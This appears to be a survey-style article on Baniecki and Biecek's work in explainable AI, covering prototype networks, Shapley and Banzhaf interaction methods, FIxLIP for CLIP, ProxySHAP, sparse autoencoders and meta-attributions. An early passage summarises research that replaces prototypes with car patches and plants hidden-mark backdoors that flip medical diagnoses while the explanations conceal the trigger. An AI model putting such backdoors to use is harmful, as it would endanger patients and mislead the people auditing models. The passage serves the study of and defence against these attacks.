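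In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether this reasoning is as clear as it looks. They replaced the prototypes in networks that recognise bird species with patches from pictures of cars. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate of the three networks, but from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. One altered network identified a small seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight.

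The network compares patches by their internal vectors, and patches with similar vectors may not look alike to a person. When a displayed match looks sensible, viewers tend to assume that the network relied on the same resemblance they see. Most people would notice if a patch showed a headlight, but the most accurate network scored 85.6% with patches from bird species outside its dataset, and a viewer could easily accept those patches as a reasonable explanation.

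In a second experiment, the researchers trained prototype networks to change their diagnosis of a skin lesion or bone X-ray when a small mark appeared in the image. The diagnosis changed for about 85% of marked images, and the explanation often did not highlight the mark. Looking through the prototypes beforehand would not reveal the problem, because none of the images that illustrate them contains the mark.

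Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker who has full access to the data and the model and, for the medical attack, can also influence training. This is more access than the attack on partial dependence requires. A supplier that trains a model for a hospital would have it, but an outsider who can only submit images would not.

The main remedy Baniecki and Biecek propose is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, such as wing colour, and then uses only those concepts to choose a species. It has no prototypes that an attacker could replace with car parts, and a user can check a named concept against the image more easily than a highlighted patch. Labelling the concepts takes work, though, and newer versions that generate them automatically may give attackers another way to manipulate the model. Baniecki and Biecek also knew of no studies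 that had tested these models against hidden triggers, so the case for them so far rests on their design.

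## Interactions and internal features in vision-language models

Most of the explanations described so far give each feature one score. In the earlier example, where A alone adds 10, B alone adds 20 and both together add 50, the Shapley values of 20 and 30 do not show that 20 of the 50 comes from the interaction between A and B. Much of Baniecki's work since 2024 has focused on measuring such interactions, especially in models that match images with text.

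### Scores for pairs

When a model has more than two features, the interaction between A and B can depend on which others are present. For a set $T$ of other features, it is

$$\Delta_{AB}(T) = v(T \cup \{A,B\}) - v(T \cup \{A\}) - v(T \cup \{B\}) + v(T)$$

A positive result means the features reinforce each other, as latitude and longitude do when a house's price depends on its exact location. A negative result means they overlap. The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{AB}(T)$ over all possible sets $T$, giving each size of set the same total weight.

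Several variants, known together as Shapley interactions, also make the single and pair scores add up to the whole prediction. In the example, the scores are 10 for A, 20 for B and 20 for the pair. For the earlier model, which has the same Shapley values but no interaction, they are 20, 30 and 0, so the two models can be distinguished by these scores.

The Banzhaf value is an alternative to the Shapley value that weights all sets equally, which is the same as including every other feature with probability 0.5. The weighted Banzhaf value lets the analyst choose this probability, $p$, and so control how complete the model's inputs are. Since A adds 10 without B and 30 with B, its value is $10(1-p) + 30p$, which is 20 at $p = 0.5$ and 26 at $p = 0.8$. At $p = 0.8$, B gets 36, so the two values add up to 62 instead of 50. Weighted Banzhaf values therefore don't divide up a prediction as Shapley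 values do.

### The shapiq package

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is a Python package that computes interaction scores for groups of features of any size. It extends shap, a popular package that mostly handles single features. A user supplies a model, some data and a maximum group size, and can plot the result as a network with lines between interacting features.

As with ordinary Shapley values, calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, so each extra feature doubles the work. The package therefore includes 14 algorithms that estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, and a faster method for decision trees that uses the trees' structure.

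To compare the algorithms, the team built 100 test problems from 11 applications, such as explaining predictions and deciding how much each training record is worth. They stored the correct answers for 2,042 configurations so other researchers don't have to recompute them. No algorithm was always best. Regression-based methods did well at explaining single predictions, while methods that group subsets by size did well at valuing training data, where the number of records strongly affects the result.

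Shapley values combined with pair scores reproduced the models' outputs much better than Shapley values alone. However, Muschalik and colleagues warn that users can pick the wrong type of interaction score or misread an explanation because it contains too much information. Participants in Baniecki's earlier user study complained about the effort of reading four plots.

### Which patches go with which words

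A vision-language encoder such as CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores how well they match by the angle between them. Baniecki, Muschalik, Fumagalli and three co-authors explain such scores with a method called FIxLIP, which they introduced in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches (49 or 196, depending on the version of CLIP) and the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
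2. Make many incomplete copies of the image and of the caption, keeping each patch or token with probability $p$. Zeros replace the hidden patches, and the text encoder ignores the hidden tokens.
3. Compute the similarity of every incomplete image with every incomplete caption.
4. Find the single scores $e_i$ and pair scores $e_{ij}$ that best reproduce these similarities.

For a set $M$ of visible patches and tokens, the last step fits

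$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

where $\nu(M)$ is the model's similarity score.

The third step takes little computation because CLIP processes images and texts separately. A thousand incomplete images and a thousand incomplete captions produce a million similarity scores from only 2,000 encoder runs. This requires hiding patches and tokens independently, which Banzhaf weights allow, but nobody knows whether Shapley weights do. The shortcut made querying the model more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about five times faster. The calculation is still slow compared with older methods, which give one score per token and take about a second. The main experiments used about two million similarity scores per explanation.

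The choice of $p$ matters because CLIP may behave oddly on unnatural inputs. At $p = 0.5$, a typical copy lacks half its patches and words, so the picture may be unrecognisable and the caption ambiguous. A higher $p$ keeps the inputs more realistic but also changes what the explanation describes. On 1,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, $p = 0.7$ gave more accurate explanations when less than half the input was missing, and $p = 0.3$ when more was missing. The right setting therefore depends on which inputs the user wants to understand.

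The team used MS COCO to test whether an explanation could identify the parts of an input that raise or lower the similarity score. They removed or added parts in the order given by the explanation and recorded the score. FIxLIP did better than three existing methods. Those methods' rankings correlated at only about 0.5 with CLIP's actual scores on partly hidden inputs.

A second test used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The team put four photographs in a grid and wrote a text naming one to four of the objects shown. An explanation scored well if it linked each word positively to the right photograph and negatively to the others. Random links would score 0.25.

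| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one score per token) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (only pairs of a patch and a word) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods with one score per token were bound to do badly with four objects, because they cannot show which word belongs to which photograph. XCLIP beat FIxLIP when the text named several objects but did poorly on MS COCO, probably because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or within the text. The two tests therefore measure different things, although both are meant to show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The grid test also relies on CLIP itself linking each word to the right object, so an accurate explanation loses points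 if CLIP confuses two objects.

High scores also don't show that people understand the model better. The best evidence that FIxLIP can help is an example where the strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to a part of the picture showing the word "dollar". CLIP had matched the image and caption partly for the wrong reason, which a developer would want to know. The team recommends studying whether users reliably notice such problems, which is still an open question.

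### Long medical captions

Biecek's group, this time without Baniecki, applied FIxLIP to harder material, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) reported weaknesses, though the test wasn't fully independent because Biecek had helped develop FIxLIP.

One problem with applying FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP is that the model splits medical terms into fragments. "Saddle embolus", a large blood clot in the lungs, becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP may then hide "dle" and keep "sad", which produces a meaningless caption and spreads the term's importance over four fragments. The team used a grammar parser to join related tokens, then hid or showed each group as a whole. With "saddle embolus" as one unit, most of the importance went to the clot.

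The second weakness appears with captions of more than 30 words, for which the original method had to handle over 70 patches and tokens. Grouping could reduce these to fewer than 15 units. Adjusted $R^2$, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, was much higher with grouping and fell below zero for two samples without it. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that their 50,000 queries per explanation, far fewer than in the original experiments, may have been too few for the ungrouped version.

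Grouping also scored slightly higher than the original method, 0.79 against 0.73, when the team added and removed parts of images with short captions. On long captions, the original did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues think this is because it captured how adverbs and other background words affected BiomedCLIP. If so, an explanation that leaves out these effects is easier to read but describes the model less completely.

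### ProxySHAP

Baniecki's two papers from May 2026 are about interactions, and both continue his work with Fumagalli. On the group's staff page, he instead emphasizes attacks and evaluation.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a method meant to reduce the number of model queries needed to estimate interactions. ProxySHAP queries the model on a sample of feature subsets and trains decision trees to predict the model's output from which features are present. The trees serve as a proxy that takes less computation to run than the model. The team derived a formula that calculates the trees' interactions exactly from their leaves, without checking every subset.

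The trees will not match the model perfectly, so ProxySHAP can also correct for their errors. If $\hat\nu$ is the proxy for the model's output $\nu$, then the interaction of a group $S$ is

$$\phi_S(\nu) = \phi_S(\hat\nu) + \phi_S(\nu - \hat\nu)$$

The first term is exact, but the second is estimated from the sampled subsets. Suppose the true interaction is 20 and the trees give 17. A correction of 3 would fix this, but if the estimated correction is typically off by 10, the result is more accurate without it.

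For Shapley interactions in groups of up to $k$ features, the team proved that the variance of the correction grows at most in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of queries. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best existing methods, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the models behind the tabular datasets were sets of decision trees, which may have favoured ProxySHAP's tree-based proxy. The advantage also held for language models, image models and other models that don't use trees.

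The team then used ProxySHAP to compute FIxLIP explanations for 200 MS COCO pairs, with between 1,000 and 100,000 queries each. It gave better explanations than FIxLIP's own regression for the same computing time. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations, so the uncorrected version worked best on CLIP. ProxySHAP reduces the computation needed for explanations, but a poor method of hiding patches and words would affect it just as it affects FIxLIP.

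### Features inside CLIP

FIxLIP and ProxySHAP analyze a model by changing its inputs. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) instead examines the vectors that CLIP produces. One version of CLIP represents each image as 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the original from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a smile. It is hard to keep the number of active features low without losing information. One approach penalises activity, which also weakens the features that should be active. Another, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so a picture of a blank wall gets as many features as a picture of a crowded street.

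Zaigrajew and his co-authors trained their autoencoder to rebuild each vector several times, from a small number of its strongest features and then from twice as many, continuing up to the full dictionary. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the $i$-th attempt to rebuild the vector $x$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each attempt counts. The few strongest features must roughly reconstruct the vector by themselves, and the rest add detail. The design is called a Matryoshka autoencoder because the sets of features fit inside each other like Russian dolls. Two other groups proposed it independently at about the same time. Once trained, the autoencoder can use as many features as each image needs.

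The table shows results on ImageNet with a dictionary of 6,144 features.

| Autoencoder | Inactive features | Variance lost in rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty (stronger of two settings) | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| TopK, 64 features | 95.0% | 17.2% |
| TopK, 256 features | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on few features | 82.9% | 0.7% |

The Matryoshka versions lose very little information, but they are not very sparse. For a typical image, 82.9% of the dictionary is inactive, which leaves about 1,050 active features, more than the 768 numbers in the original vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues think many weak activations help rebuild the vector without representing a concept.

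They named the features by comparing each one with CLIP's vectors for words in a vocabulary. In the version they used for applications, 140 features, about 2% of the dictionary, had names that passed their checks. These included colours and textures, groups of three, and countries. Some of the others may represent ideas too complex for a single word, and the team suggests using language models to describe them.

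With named features, researchers can run experiments that outside methods do not allow. The team took a photograph of an Irish police car, increased the "germany" feature, converted the result back into a CLIP vector and searched for similar images. The original photograph remained the closest match, but the second closest was now a German police car. In another test, they trained a classifier to predict gender from CLIP vectors of celebrity photographs. Increasing the "bearded" or "glasses" feature moved its predictions towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved them towards female.

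This is better evidence of bias than a correlation between hair colour and predictions, because the team changed the feature directly. But it has the same weakness as hiding patches, because a large enough increase in a feature may move the vector so far from the original that no real image would have it.

### The Metagame

The second paper from May 2026, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026), combines changes to the input with methods that use a model's internal workings. For any method that gives each feature a score, it measures how much every other feature contributes to that score.

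In the example with A and B, A's Shapley value is 20. If B is absent, it is 10. A therefore contributes 10 by itself, and B contributes the other 10 to A's score. Likewise, B's score of 30 consists of 20 of its own and 10 from A. For more than two features, the contribution of $j$ to the score of $i$ is a Shapley value in a new game, in which the players are all the features except $i$ and the total is the score of $i$:

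$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i(S)$ is the score of $i$ when only the features in $S$ are visible. Baniecki and colleagues call $\varphi_{j \to i}$ a meta-attribution and proved that a feature's own effect and the contributions from other features add up to its original score.

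One of their examples is the function $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 20, of which 2 comes from $x_1$ alone and 18 from the interaction. An earlier method, integrated Hessians, gives $x_2$ an individual effect of 8, whereas meta-attributions correctly give it 0, because $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1 = 0$.

They can also differ by direction. With integrated gradients as the underlying method, $x_2$ contributes 6 to the score of $x_1$, while $x_1$ contributes 12 to the score of $x_2$. With Shapley values, both contributions are 9. The function is the same in both cases, so the direction depends on the attribution method as well as the model, and users should not read it as cause and effect.

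For CLIP, the team hid words from the caption and recorded how an existing method's heat map of the image changed. A caption has few words, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. In the grid test, which uses four photographs and four named objects, this raised the score of an attention-based method from 0.25 to 0.90 and Grad-ECLIP's from 0.25 to 0.84. FIxLIP scored 0.79 and took much longer. The team also tried other ways of hiding inputs and got similar results. However, XCLIP had already shown that a method can do well on the grid test and poorly on MS COCO.

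The team also applied the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. An existing technique, ConceptAttention, marks where each concept on a list, such as "dog", appears in an image, but the result for one concept depends on which others are listed. Averaging the results over different lists raised the share of correctly marked image points from 61% to 80% on one dataset with several concepts per list, and from 57% to 71% on another.

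The evidence for language models is weaker. In a recipe request to Google's Gemma 3, the method found strong interactions between "honey" and "butter" and between "is" and "vegan". It also found many of the interactions that people had marked in a small set of prompts. Baniecki and his co-authors call this part a qualitative showcase and say a proper comparison would need tests of faithfulness, such as removing and adding pairs of tokens.
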